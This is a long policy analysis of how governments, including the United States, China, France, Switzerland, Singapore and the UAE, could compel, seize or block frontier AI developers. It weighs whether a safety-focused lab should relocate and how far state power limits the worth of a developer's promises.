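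The EU treaties leave national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". They also let a state withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and they do not stop it from nationalising a company. But in October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments must follow EU privacy law when they order telecoms companies to keep or hand over users' data, even for national security. The court added that EU law does not apply in the same way when a state's own agencies collect the data without imposing duties on a company. An order to a developer is therefore easier to challenge in European courts than secret copying by an intelligence service.

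EU law also makes golden shares harder to keep. The Court of Justice has struck down several, including one that Britain held in its main airport company, because they discourage investors from other countries. It accepted Belgium's golden shares in energy networks because officials had only a narrow power to object and had to act quickly and give reasons. A state could probably defend a veto over exports of model weights on similar grounds, but not a general right to approve a developer's decisions.

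France, where the developer Mistral is based, rewrote its requisition law in August 2023. The cabinet can now requisition any person, company, property or service it needs to deal with a threat to the life of the nation, to the population, to French territory or to the country's institutions. The threat can be "current or foreseeable", so ministers do not have to wait for a war. The prime minister can act alone in urgent cases if national defence requires it. The law also lets officials order defence suppliers to fill state contracts before other work.

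The French law is broader than the DPA. It expressly covers services and people, so the government could requisition both a hosted model and the engineers who run it. France compensates owners, traditionally for direct material loss but not for lost profits.

French governments do use such powers. In March 2020, two weeks before the first lockdown, the prime minister requisitioned stocks of protective masks. In October 2022 officials ordered striking fuel-depot workers back to their posts, and a court in Rouen refused to suspend one of the orders. Both cases relied on laws other than the one revised in 2023. The Rouen case was an urgent claim that officials had seriously violated a basic freedom, and a judge must normally rule on such claims within 48 hours.

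France's Constitutional Council can stop a nationalisation law, which British courts cannot do. In January 1982 it blocked President Mitterrand's plan to nationalise banks and industrial groups because the compensation was inadequate. Parliament passed a version with higher compensation the next month, and the owners still lost their companies.

### Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

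Switzerland's constitution requires full compensation for expropriation. It also lets the government, a council of seven ministers, issue temporary emergency orders against serious threats to public order or security without asking parliament first.

In 2007 the ministers used these powers to have files secretly destroyed. Investigators had seized the files from the Tinners, a family of engineers suspected of helping a nuclear smuggling network. They included designs for nuclear weapons, but they were also evidence in a criminal case. The public found out the following year. In 2009 officials discovered that copies of some files had survived in the prosecutors' archives, so a state may fail to delete a file even when it tries.

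The ministers acted just as quickly in March 2023, when the bank Credit Suisse was close to collapse. Over a weekend they changed the law so that UBS could take over Credit Suisse without a shareholder vote, and the financial regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. In October 2025, after Credit Suisse had ceased to exist, a Swiss court found that the regulator had lacked a sound legal basis for cancelling the bonds, and the regulator appealed.

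Singapore's Significant Investments Review Act, passed in January 2024, is better suited to controlling an AI developer than most of the laws above. A minister can designate any company that operates in Singapore if national security requires it. The company then needs approval for large changes in ownership and to appoint its chief executive and directors. In serious cases the minister can put someone else in charge of the company's business, which would be capture in the full sense even if the shareholders kept all their shares.

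A designated company can appeal to a tribunal, whose decision is final. Singapore's constitution does not include a general right to property, so compensation depends on ordinary legislation. Under the separate Cybersecurity Act 2018, a minister can direct anyone to take measures against a serious and imminent threat to national security, which can include handing over technical information about a computer system.

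The United Arab Emirates has tried to reassure foreign companies by creating financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The zones have their own commercial laws and English-language courts, but a 2004 federal law keeps federal criminal law in force there. A developer in a free zone could have a contract dispute heard by a foreign judge and still face a federal criminal investigation. The constitution allows the state to take private property only for the public benefit and with just compensation.

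The Emirati state may rarely need to compel a local developer because it has close ties to the main ones. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models, and the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs the AI company G42. An independent foreign lab would lack these ties, but it would probably depend on the same people for electricity, land and chips.

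### How the powers compare

The table gives one important power for each state.

| Power | Who can order | Trigger | Secrecy | Court review | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: DPA orders | The president or a department | A national defence need | No gag | Independent courts, usually after the order takes effect | Normally the usual price |
| China: intelligence law demands | Intelligence agencies | Intelligence work, which the law does not define | Recipients must protect intelligence secrets | No clear way to suspend a demand | State rules on losses |
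| Britain: emergency regulations | The government, with Parliament's later approval | A serious emergency | Public | Courts can quash them | The regulations can exclude it |
| European Union: priority requests | The Commission, once the Council declares an emergency | A shortage of goods | Little need, as companies may decline | EU courts | A fair price |
| France: requisition | The cabinet, or the prime minister alone if urgent | A current or foreseeable threat | Normally by public decree | A ruling within 48 hours in some urgent cases | Direct loss |
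| Switzerland: emergency orders | The seven ministers | A serious threat to order or security | Possible, as with the Tinner files | Independent courts, sometimes years later | Full, for expropriation |
| Singapore: special administration | A minister | National security or a threat to an important service | Outsiders would probably notice a new manager | A tribunal with the final say | Set by legislation |
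| United Arab Emirates: taking property | Federal or local government | Public benefit | Little published practice | State courts | Just compensation |

The powers written into law are more alike than the states' reputations suggest. Britain's secret notice to Apple, an American surveillance directive and a demand under China's Article 14 all require a company to help the government and keep that help secret. France can requisition on grounds at least as broad as those in China's mobilisation law, so a comparison of the statutes alone might suggest that a developer is safer in China than in France.

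The courts are the main reason to reject that conclusion. Truman lost the steel mills after 55 days, and Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic after 27 days. The judges in both cases did not have to fear the president. No comparable public case exists of a Chinese company defeating a demand from the security services. Secrecy rules cannot fully explain this, because foreign investors would want to hear about such a victory. Independent courts protect a developer less when officials can copy its weights in an afternoon, but they still make officials explain their actions and can restore control of the company.

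Legal limits on a government are less reliable when it can change the law quickly. A British government with a majority can get a new power in a day, and Swiss ministers can act over a weekend. An American president usually needs both houses of Congress to approve a new power, and Congress has failed for more than a year to agree on a long-term renewal of the DPA. This slowness gives US developers some protection against new powers, but none against creative uses of old ones, such as the June export letter.

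Past practice is the hardest of these to judge. The United States has by far the longest public record of pressure on frontier developers, but it also has most of the developers. Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates have little or no public record of compelling an independent developer, perhaps because they have never had one important enough. The Dutch law used against Nexperia had gone unused for 73 years, so a lawyer judging it by its record in 2024 would have considered it harmless.

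How a state has treated its most important industry is a good guide to how it would treat a frontier AI developer of similar importance. In 2023, when banking was Switzerland's most important industry, the Swiss government set aside the rights of Credit Suisse's shareholders in a weekend. A frontier developer that became as important to the Swiss economy as the country's second-largest bank should expect the government to act as fast.

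## Whether a safety-focused lab should be based elsewhere

While Anthropic was in dispute with its own government in 2026, several other governments courted it. After the Pentagon blacklisted the company, Britain's technology department drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing there. The prime minister's office supported the work, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. AI News reported that Anthropic already had around 200 staff in Britain.

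In late June, while Lutnick's export order was still in force, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital" but did not say how the move could happen, and he admitted that people would doubt it was possible (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, 2026). In October Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with its government on AI safety and model evaluation. Neither side gave an investment figure or a headcount (Constantin, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, 2026).

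A second listing or a new office would have given Anthropic another host state, but the company would have remained under American jurisdiction.

### The argument for moving

Some people think a safety-focused lab, meaning one whose main purpose is to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, should go further and leave the United States altogether. Their argument needs five premises:

1. The present host state may misuse its powers over the lab.
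2. Another state has weaker powers, or courts that control them better.
3. The lab can get there with its staff, model weights and money.
4. The old host and third states cannot reach it once it has moved.
5. The new host will protect it.

If each of the five premises had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%. But a lab could benefit from a move even if some of the premises are only partly true.

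The first premise is the easiest to accept. Rosen (2026), who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, says the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was the first of its kind against an American company. Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit disagreed about one of the measures, but the premise requires only a serious risk of misuse.

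The second premise is doubtful if it is about law. Britain, France, Switzerland and Singapore can all act against a company quickly, and Swiss courts must apply even federal statutes that conflict with the constitution. The premise is more plausible if it is about motive, because Switzerland is not competing for military dominance and its army has less use for a model that selects targets. That could change if the lab moved there and Swiss ministers came to see it as a national asset.

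### Getting out

In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. On 28 August China's commerce and science ministries revised their list of restricted technology exports for the first time in 12 years. One new entry covered technology that recommends content to individual users, which is what made TikTok valuable. ByteDance, though not named, now needed a licence to hand over its algorithm, and the sale fell through.

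The two governments settled the matter more than five years later. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American investors took over the US business. ByteDance kept just under 20% and reportedly licensed the algorithm to the venture instead of selling it. The Chinese government had taken about three weeks to block the export of the algorithm, the most important asset. The Commerce Department could block the export of an American lab's weights faster, because an is-informed letter takes effect on the day it arrives.

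The owners of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, were able to leave Russia, but only by selling at a steep discount. Yandex's parent company was Dutch and listed in New York, but nearly all its business was in Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the parent spent more than a year and a half negotiating an exit. Russian rules required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell at a discount of at least 50%. In July 2024 the parent completed the sale of its Russian businesses to a group of Russian buyers for about $5.4 billion in cash and shares. The whole group had been worth close to $30 billion in late 2021, though the war and sanctions would have destroyed much of that value even without the required discount.

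Yandex's parent company gave up businesses that brought in more than 95% of its revenue. It kept a data centre in Finland, four startups and about 1,300 staff, and renamed itself Nebius. In 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. The people who left rebuilt a valuable company, but the search engine, the Russian users' data and most of the engineers stayed in Russia.

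The United States does not force departing companies to sell at a discount, but they can still owe US tax. If the shareholders of an American company swap their shares for at least 80% of a new foreign parent, US law generally continues to tax that parent as an American company. Selling the technology to a foreign affiliate would create a taxable gain. At the $670 billion valuation used earlier, the 21% federal corporate tax could come to about $140 billion, more than Anthropic had on hand. The company would still have to pay for the computing it has committed to buy, much of it in American data centres.

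A lab with 30 staff and no valuable model could relocate with almost none of these difficulties. But founders rarely worry about nationalisation when a lab is that small. By the time a government wants what the lab has built, leaving is expensive and officials are watching the lab.

### Manus and the reach of the old host

Manus had already moved from China to Singapore when the Chinese government intervened. Engineers at a Beijing company built the first version of its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Manus moved its headquarters and core team in mid-2025. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and on 29 December it announced its sale to Meta. Press reports put the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

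On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), this was the first time China had used its foreign-investment review rules against a completed deal. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Chinese law allows no appeal, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers.

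An American company had bought a Singaporean one, so China needed some link to its own territory. Its law covers investment in China made "directly or indirectly", and the decision referred to the "Manus project" instead of any particular company. The Chambers analysis infers that officials saw one continuous project that had started in Beijing and moved abroad. Asia Times quotes Zhu Youping, a researcher at the planning agency's information centre, as saying that regulators look at where technology, data and talent come from rather than where a company is registered.

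The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) says Manus's original Chinese company no longer existed, but TechNode (2026) reported that two Beijing affiliates were still active. If TechNode is right, Manus had a stronger link to China, and another company might escape China's control by closing all its Chinese entities first.

China enforced the order without acting in Singapore. In March, officials summoned two of the founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance rather than a formal ban. A lawyer quoted by Wu, Chen and Baptista expected the move to Singapore to make enforcement harder, but noted that China could target Meta's assets in China. *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*,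 from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, says Meta probably complied without a challenge because it earns a lot from Chinese advertisers.

On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta. Manus planned to delete some of the data they had created since the purchase, after letting them back it up, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). By early September its founders were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

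China stopped the sale of Manus, but no public report suggests that it made the company return to China or hand over its technology. A lab that moved and never sought a foreign buyer might have been left alone. Semafor published the view that Manus may have managed its exit badly and that other Chinese start-ups can still leave. Leaving is harder now, because rules in force since 1 July 2026 require approval for a wide range of outward investment. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, companies that defy an order can be fined up to 10% of a deal's value.

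### American reach through suppliers, money and staff

The United States uses a similar test of origin, so a lab could still need an American licence to send California-trained weights from Zurich to Singapore.

American export rules also cover some things made entirely abroad. The foreign direct product rule covers items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that come from a factory that depends on equipment made with them. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended this rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, because its factories used American tools. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, although it had also sold one of its phone brands.

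Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American design or tools, so the department could cut off a relocated lab's supply in the same way. A short-lived Biden administration rule of January 2025 exempted 18 close allies from limits on importing such chips, but not Switzerland or Singapore. The rule would also have covered some model weights trained abroad, and a future government could bring it back.

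Cloud services are even easier to withdraw. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and by May the prosecutor had reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. To impose sanctions of this kind, the president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, which is easier to claim about a company in Zurich than about one in San Francisco.

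Sanctions would also stop Americans from investing in the lab. Narrower rules already bar them from funding some Chinese AI companies. A small research group might manage without American money, but a lab that wanted to train frontier models would struggle to raise tens of billions of dollars elsewhere.

The US government would also have leverage over the lab through its American staff. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required US citizens and green-card holders to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving all Chinese customers. A similar rule aimed at a Swiss lab could stop half its researchers from working there, even if it didn't regulate the company itself.

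The lab would also lose some legal protection by moving. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and Anthropic's main victory in August 2026 was based on the First Amendment. A foreign company with business in the United States can still demand a fair procedure, as the Chinese company Hesai did, but it would have fewer ways to challenge an order.

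### Neutrality and protection

Around 1950, Boris Hagelin moved his cipher-machine business from Sweden to Switzerland, reportedly in part because Sweden planned to take control of technology important to its defence. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company, Crypto AG, for $5.75 million, using a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their ownership. The agencies had many of its machines built so that they could read the messages. More than 100 governments bought the machines, partly because Switzerland was neutral.

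The Germans sold their share in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Most employees never knew. After journalists exposed the operation in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about it since 1993 and had mostly kept it from ministers.

Hagelin escaped one state's control but later sold his company to two others. A modern lab with well-known investors would be harder to buy secretly, but an intelligence service could recruit a few of its engineers for much less than the price of the company. The lab's Swiss address would not help outsiders detect this, and might make them less suspicious.

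A host state can also give in to open pressure from another country. In February 2009, when the US Justice Department was threatening to prosecute the bank UBS for helping Americans evade tax, Switzerland's financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over data on fewer than 300 customers immediately, bypassing the procedure that would have let them object first. A Swiss court ruled this unlawful in 2010, but the country's highest court reversed that ruling in 2011, more than two years after the US had received the files.

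Swiss ministers feared that a prosecution would destroy UBS and badly damage the economy. They might take fewer risks to protect a foreign lab with a few hundred employees. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and agreed to cut it to 15% only in November, after Swiss companies had promised to invest heavily in the United States. A government under such pressure could be tempted to trade away a lab's independence.

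Singapore did not defend Manus against China's order. Its government said nothing in public about it until July, when a minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that the intervention had not violated local laws, according to Caixin Global (2026). He was probably right, since China had acted on people and companies it had power over. But a lab that moves abroad for protection needs a host government that will object to foreign pressure even when it is lawful.

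### A Swiss lab with American computers

Suppose a lab is incorporated in Zurich and has 200 staff there, 120 of them US citizens. It has no American subsidiary. It trains its models in an American cloud company's data centre in Oregon and keeps a backup of the weights on its own machines in Zurich.

The Commerce Department sends the lab an export letter like the one Anthropic received. Because the weights are in Oregon, the lab needs a licence to bring them to Zurich, even if the person downloading them is American. The cloud company is not allowed to knowingly help with an unlicensed transfer. The department would also treat the backup as American in origin, because the lab trained the model in Oregon, and could require a licence to send it to another country. But the department can't use the letter to make anyone in Zurich delete the backup. If the lab has enough computers in Switzerland,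 it can keep running the old model there, but it can't bring the new one home without a licence.

Next, the Pentagon places a rated order for the model under the DPA. A Swiss company without an American office can ignore the order, because American officials have no power to enforce it in Zurich. The Pentagon has supply arrangements with several allies, but foreign companies take part voluntarily. The government could still send a rated order for computing to the cloud company, which would have to serve the Pentagon first and might leave the lab short of computing. The government could not easily make the cloud company supply the model, because the model is not one of the cloud company's products. Nor could the order make the 120 Americans work for the Pentagon.

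Finally, Switzerland calls up its army in a crisis. Its Military Act then requires everyone to make available any property the army needs, in return for compensation. Officials can take the machines in Zurich that hold the backup. They can't enter the data centre in Oregon, so to get the newest weights they would have to order the lab's directors to download them. The directors would then have to disobey either the Swiss order or the American letter.

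| | American export letter | DPA order | Swiss requisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in Oregon | Keeps them there | Probably cannot transfer them | Reaches them only through the directors |
| Backup in Zurich | May restrict sending it abroad | No effect | Can take it |
| Computing in Oregon | No direct effect | Can put the Pentagon first | No effect |
| American staff in Zurich | A related rule could bar them from helping | Cannot make them work | They must obey Swiss law or leave |

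A lab that moves out of the United States gains real protection against an order to build or retrain a model for the Pentagon, but almost none against an order that stops its work. Whether the move is worthwhile therefore depends on which of these its founders fear more. Someone who mainly worries that a government will use the lab's work for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons may find being stopped acceptable.

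If the lab opened a sales office in San Francisco, that office could receive a rated order, and the lab would have to obey it or leave the American market. If the lab moved its training from Oregon to Zurich, the export letter would have much less effect, but Switzerland could then seize everything the lab has.

### Reasons to stay

A lab that stays in the United States keeps the protection of American courts, which ruled against the government over its seizure of the steel mills and its blacklisting of Anthropic. The government largely obeyed those rulings.

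An American lab also has influence in Washington. Sellers persuaded the General Services Administration to drop its broad licence over AI systems, and members of Congress from both parties questioned the June export order. A foreign lab can hire lobbyists there, but it has no voters or factories in any member's district. If the most cautious developer left, officials would take more of their advice from those that remained.

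The strongest practical reason to stay is probably protection from theft. American agencies can warn a developer about foreign spies and help improve its security, and few small states could offer as much. A lab that moved abroad would also become a lawful target for American intelligence agencies, which need no warrant to break into a foreign company's computers overseas. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had entered Huawei's servers and copied source code. Moving to a friendly country would offer little protection. Other leaked documents described an American and British operation to steal encryption keys from Gemalto, a Dutch maker of phone SIM cards. Gemalto concluded in 2015 that the operation had probably taken place, but denied a massive theft of keys.

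Supporters of moving can answer that American agencies may demand something in return for their help, as the NSA reportedly did when it asked for the pause in code-breaking research, and that a lab able to leave is harder to coerce. The second argument holds only if officials believe the threat and cannot block the exit. If a developer announced that it was considering leaving, officials might respond with an export letter the same day.

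### Splitting a lab between states

A lab could instead divide itself across countries so that no single government controls all of it. How well this works depends on what the lab divides and whether one part is useful without the others.

Splitting staff between countries is the most common arrangement and the least risky. If the US government barred foreigners from the newest models, a London team could continue with older models or published work. Neither government could seize all of the lab's knowledge, because staff in the other country would hold much of it.

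Putting a full copy of the weights in each country protects the lab from losing them but makes them easier to take. If each of two hosts had an independent 10% chance of demanding the weights over a decade, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19%. If using the weights required both hosts to cooperate, the relevant chance would be that both demanded them, which is 1%. In practice the two demands are not independent, because a crisis that frightens one government will probably frighten the other.

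Cryptography can provide the second arrangement for stored weights. The lab encrypts the file and divides the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, but any two together learn nothing about it. If two key holders live in the United States, two in Switzerland and one in Singapore, no government can open the file by arresting the holders in its territory. Those arrests wouldn't lock the lab out either, because at least three holders would remain in the other countries. But the lab has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the computers could still copy them.

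A lab can also give a foreign foundation a veto over certain decisions. An American order would still bind the managers in California. The veto would be more effective against a forced sale of shares or a change to the lab's purpose, at least until a government replaced the managers. Replacing them can split a company, as at Nexperia, where each half obeyed a different state and neither worked well alone.

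Each additional host state makes its own demands on a lab. Two governments could order the lab to do opposite things, as in the Zurich example, or they could work together. Britain and the United States already share a great deal of intelligence, so splitting a lab between London and San Francisco would protect it less than splitting it between states that trust each other less. However, a lab split between states with less mutual trust would find it harder to move staff and research between its offices.

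### Labs that only do safety research

Most of the case against moving applies to labs that train frontier models. A group that studies how models misbehave or how to make them safer may need only a few dozen people and modest computing power. It can move without attracting much attention, and because it publishes most of its work, a state would find little to seize or to restrict through export rules.

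Basing a technical project outside the United States has worked before. The organisers of the free operating system OpenBSD ran it from Canada in the 1990s, partly because American rules restricted the export of strong encryption. They kept programmers in the United States away from the encryption code, and people all over the world could download the result. This worked because the project needed programmers but no American factories or investors.

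A safety research group depends on American companies for access to the best models. If it moved from Berkeley to Zurich, it could lose that access overnight, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in June. It could still study models whose weights anyone can download, but it might miss dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

It would also be less protected if its own findings were dangerous. A group that discovered how to remove a model's safeguards, or how to make it attack computer networks, would have something governments want, and its security would probably be weaker than a frontier developer's. Such a group might do better to stay near the developers whose models it tests and do only its publishable work abroad.

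## What a developer's promises are worth when the state can override them

A developer will be subject to some state wherever it moves, so anyone who relies on its promises has to judge both whether it intends to keep them and whether a government will let it.

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep, even after it becomes a burden. In 1991, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished two kinds of reason. The promiser may still want to keep its word, perhaps because breaking it would drive away customers. Or it may have made itself unable to break it, like a shopkeeper who can truthfully tell robbers that only the bank can open the safe. An AI developer that wants to keep a promise may still have to break it if an official with power over the developer wants something else.

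### Five kinds of promise

| Promise | Power that could defeat it | Would outsiders learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage restrictions | A DPA order on new terms, or a government customer that ignores the contract | Probably of the order, which carries no gag, but probably not of misuse on a classified network |
| Pausing, or meeting safety conditions before release | An order to supply a model early, or seizure of the weights | Yes for a public release, probably not for a classified delivery |
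| Publishing research, test results and incidents | Classification, a secrecy order or a gag order | Only if they knew what to expect and when |
| Protecting model weights | A subpoena, a warrant served on the cloud provider, or seizure | Often not, and the developer might not either |
| Governance structure | A new statute, or a forced transfer of the controlling shares | Almost certainly |

The usage restrictions that Anthropic defended in February 2026 were weaker than they appeared in the public argument. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California called them "a purely contractual limit" in her August ruling. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that scan for harmful use and can sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only gives each prompt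 a risk score, which Anthropic can't see.

If a Pentagon office had used Claude to sift through Americans' data in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper. Claude's training might have made it refuse some requests, but when a model is given one small task at a time, a single task doesn't always reveal what the whole project is for.

The contract still had some value. Military lawyers could cite it to colleagues who proposed a forbidden use, and a breach would have given Anthropic grounds to stop supplying the model. Hegseth's effort to remove the two restrictions also suggests they mattered, since a customer that planned to ignore them would have had less reason to seek their removal.

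A developer can abandon a promise to pause without state pressure. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its ability to make them safe. It dropped that unilateral promise on 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while competitors continued. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, argues that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could. The shared date is poor evidence for this, because companies seldom rewrite a major policy in a day and Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms two days later.

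So far the US government has mostly pushed developers to release models later, which fits with a promise to pause. Its demands would conflict with that promise if officials wanted an unfinished model at once because they believed China was about to overtake the United States.

Some promises to publish are easier for outsiders to check than others. If a developer promises a safety report with every new model, outsiders can see when one is missing. They can't tell when it has broken a promise to disclose "significant" findings, so a government that wants silence can override that promise much more easily without being noticed.

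Protecting model weights against thieves does little against a court order, because the court can require the staff who guard the weights to copy them. A developer that promises to keep its weights secure should therefore say whether that promise covers its own government as well as criminals and foreign spies.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main structural promise is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trust has up to five trustees, who can ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to thesythesis.ai. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of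 humanity".

The trust protects the company's purpose quite well against investors. After the share offering, a fund that wants Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms will not be able to vote in a new board. The trust offers much less protection against the state, because directors have to obey a lawful order whoever elected them. The trustees could replace a chief executive who gave in too easily, but only if they knew about the order, and a gag order might prevent the company from telling them.

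Insiders can also weaken the trust. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust's power has no end date but the company can amend it. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. A government that forced out five founders could therefore end their majority vote without taking any shares.

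Porcaro suggests that the government could act more directly by seizing only the trust's special class of stock and the founders' special share, leaving everyone else's shares alone. Control of Anthropic will rest on these two holdings, neither of which carries any right to profits. The government would have to pay something for control, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hopes to list. Ordinary shareholders might struggle to claim compensation, since the company has already warned them that the trust may act against their financial interests.

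Porcaro admits that the step would be novel and that courts might be sceptical. Price is only one obstacle, because after *Youngstown* a president would still need a statute. But Porcaro is right that a structure built to keep control away from investors gives a government less to seize. Anthropic could try to reduce the risk with a clause that cancels the special shares if anyone takes them by force. The government would then have to buy a majority of the ordinary votes, which could cost up to about $700 billion at the target valuation.

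### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Suppose a developer would keep a promise for five years with a probability of 0.95 if nobody interfered. Suppose also that the state has a 5% chance of overriding the promise in each year, independently of the other years. The chance of getting through all five years without an override is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Multiplying that by the developer's own reliability gives the chance that the promise holds:

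0.95 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.74

Making the developer perfectly reliable would raise the result only to 0.77, but halving the yearly chance of an override would raise it to 0.84. In this example, outsiders who study only the chief executive's character would miss the larger risk, which is that the state overrides the developer.

Assuming a steady 5% also overstates what the promise is worth. A government is most likely to override a promise to hold back dangerous models when that promise matters most, during a war scare or after a sudden advance in AI.

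The other illustration concerns secret orders. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a developer has received one, and that any such order has a 30% chance of leaking. Nothing has leaked. Out of 100 developers in this position, 20 would have an order and 6 of those orders would have leaked. Among the 94 developers with no leak, 14 would still have an order:

(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15

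Silence has therefore lowered the estimate only from 20% to about 15%. If 90% of secret orders leaked, silence would lower it to about 2%, but the record does not support such a high leak rate over a short period. For example, Yahoo lost its case in the secret court in 2008, and the public took about five years to learn that Yahoo was the company involved.

### What Anthropic told investors

Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an override precisely, but Anthropic had to describe the risk in its October 2026 IPO filing. The company wrote that its public positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It warned of investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. It also listed the Pentagon case, a possible return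 of export controls, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's testing framework. It still expects to continue its political advocacy.

*Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) quotes a further warning about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Nolan counts possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing, but Porcaro thinks Anthropic may have overlooked the cheap way for a state to nationalise it.

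These warnings cover risks that Anthropic's lawyers think are possible, including some they may think unlikely. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk but have little reason to sue over an unlikely one it included. The absence of a warning isn't reassuring either, because securities rules forbid companies to include classified information in their filings.

The filing also gives a reason to doubt the 0.95 in the first illustration. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, links this admission to critics' worry that shareholder pressure will increasingly conflict with the company's safety commitments.

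### Ways to make promises sturdier

A developer can begin by stating when the law might stop it from keeping a promise. This is easy to do and keeps customers from relying on more than the company can deliver. But an exception for anything "the government asks for" would leave little of the promise in place. The delay of GPT-5.6 and the reported pause in code-breaking research both began as requests, so an exception limited to binding orders would not have applied to either. The developer could also promise to announce, wherever the law allows, which commitment an order had suspended and for how long.

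Some companies use a warrant canary, a regularly repeated statement that they have not received a secret order. If an order arrives with a gag, the company stops repeating the statement, and readers can infer why. Riseup, an email service for activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016. In February 2017 it confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants and that a gag had stopped it from updating the statement.

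A canary that people trusted would help a lot. If a developer in the second illustration had a 60% chance of dropping its canary after receiving an order, a canary still in place would lower the estimated chance that it had received one from 15% to about 7%. In practice, canaries are hard to interpret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its partners stopped tracking them in 2016, after a year in which changes often had innocent explanations. No American court has clearly decided whether the government can make a company keep publishing a canary that has become false, and Australia has banned even statements about the absence of certain warrants. A canary is also useless if investigators serve the order on a cloud provider and the developer never hears of it.

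A company can instead design its product so that the company cannot comply with a state's demands. Apple did this when it let users hold their own encryption keys, though Britain then ordered it to keep a way in. Anthropic had no access to Claude on Pentagon systems, which helped it in court but also left it unable to check whether the Pentagon was respecting the two restrictions. A neutral party could do that checking. Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, so Congress could let an inspector general review the scores and report any forbidden use to the committees that oversee the military.

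A duty to litigate commits the developer to challenge an order in court. In November 2020 Microsoft promised to contest every government request for its business and public-sector customers' data where it had a lawful basis to do so. Anthropic has been inconsistent, suing over the blacklisting but not over the June export letter, which many lawyers thought unlawful. A binding promise would remove the temptation to forgo a lawsuit in the hope of a deal. It would do little to protect model weights, which officials could copy before a judge had read the complaint.

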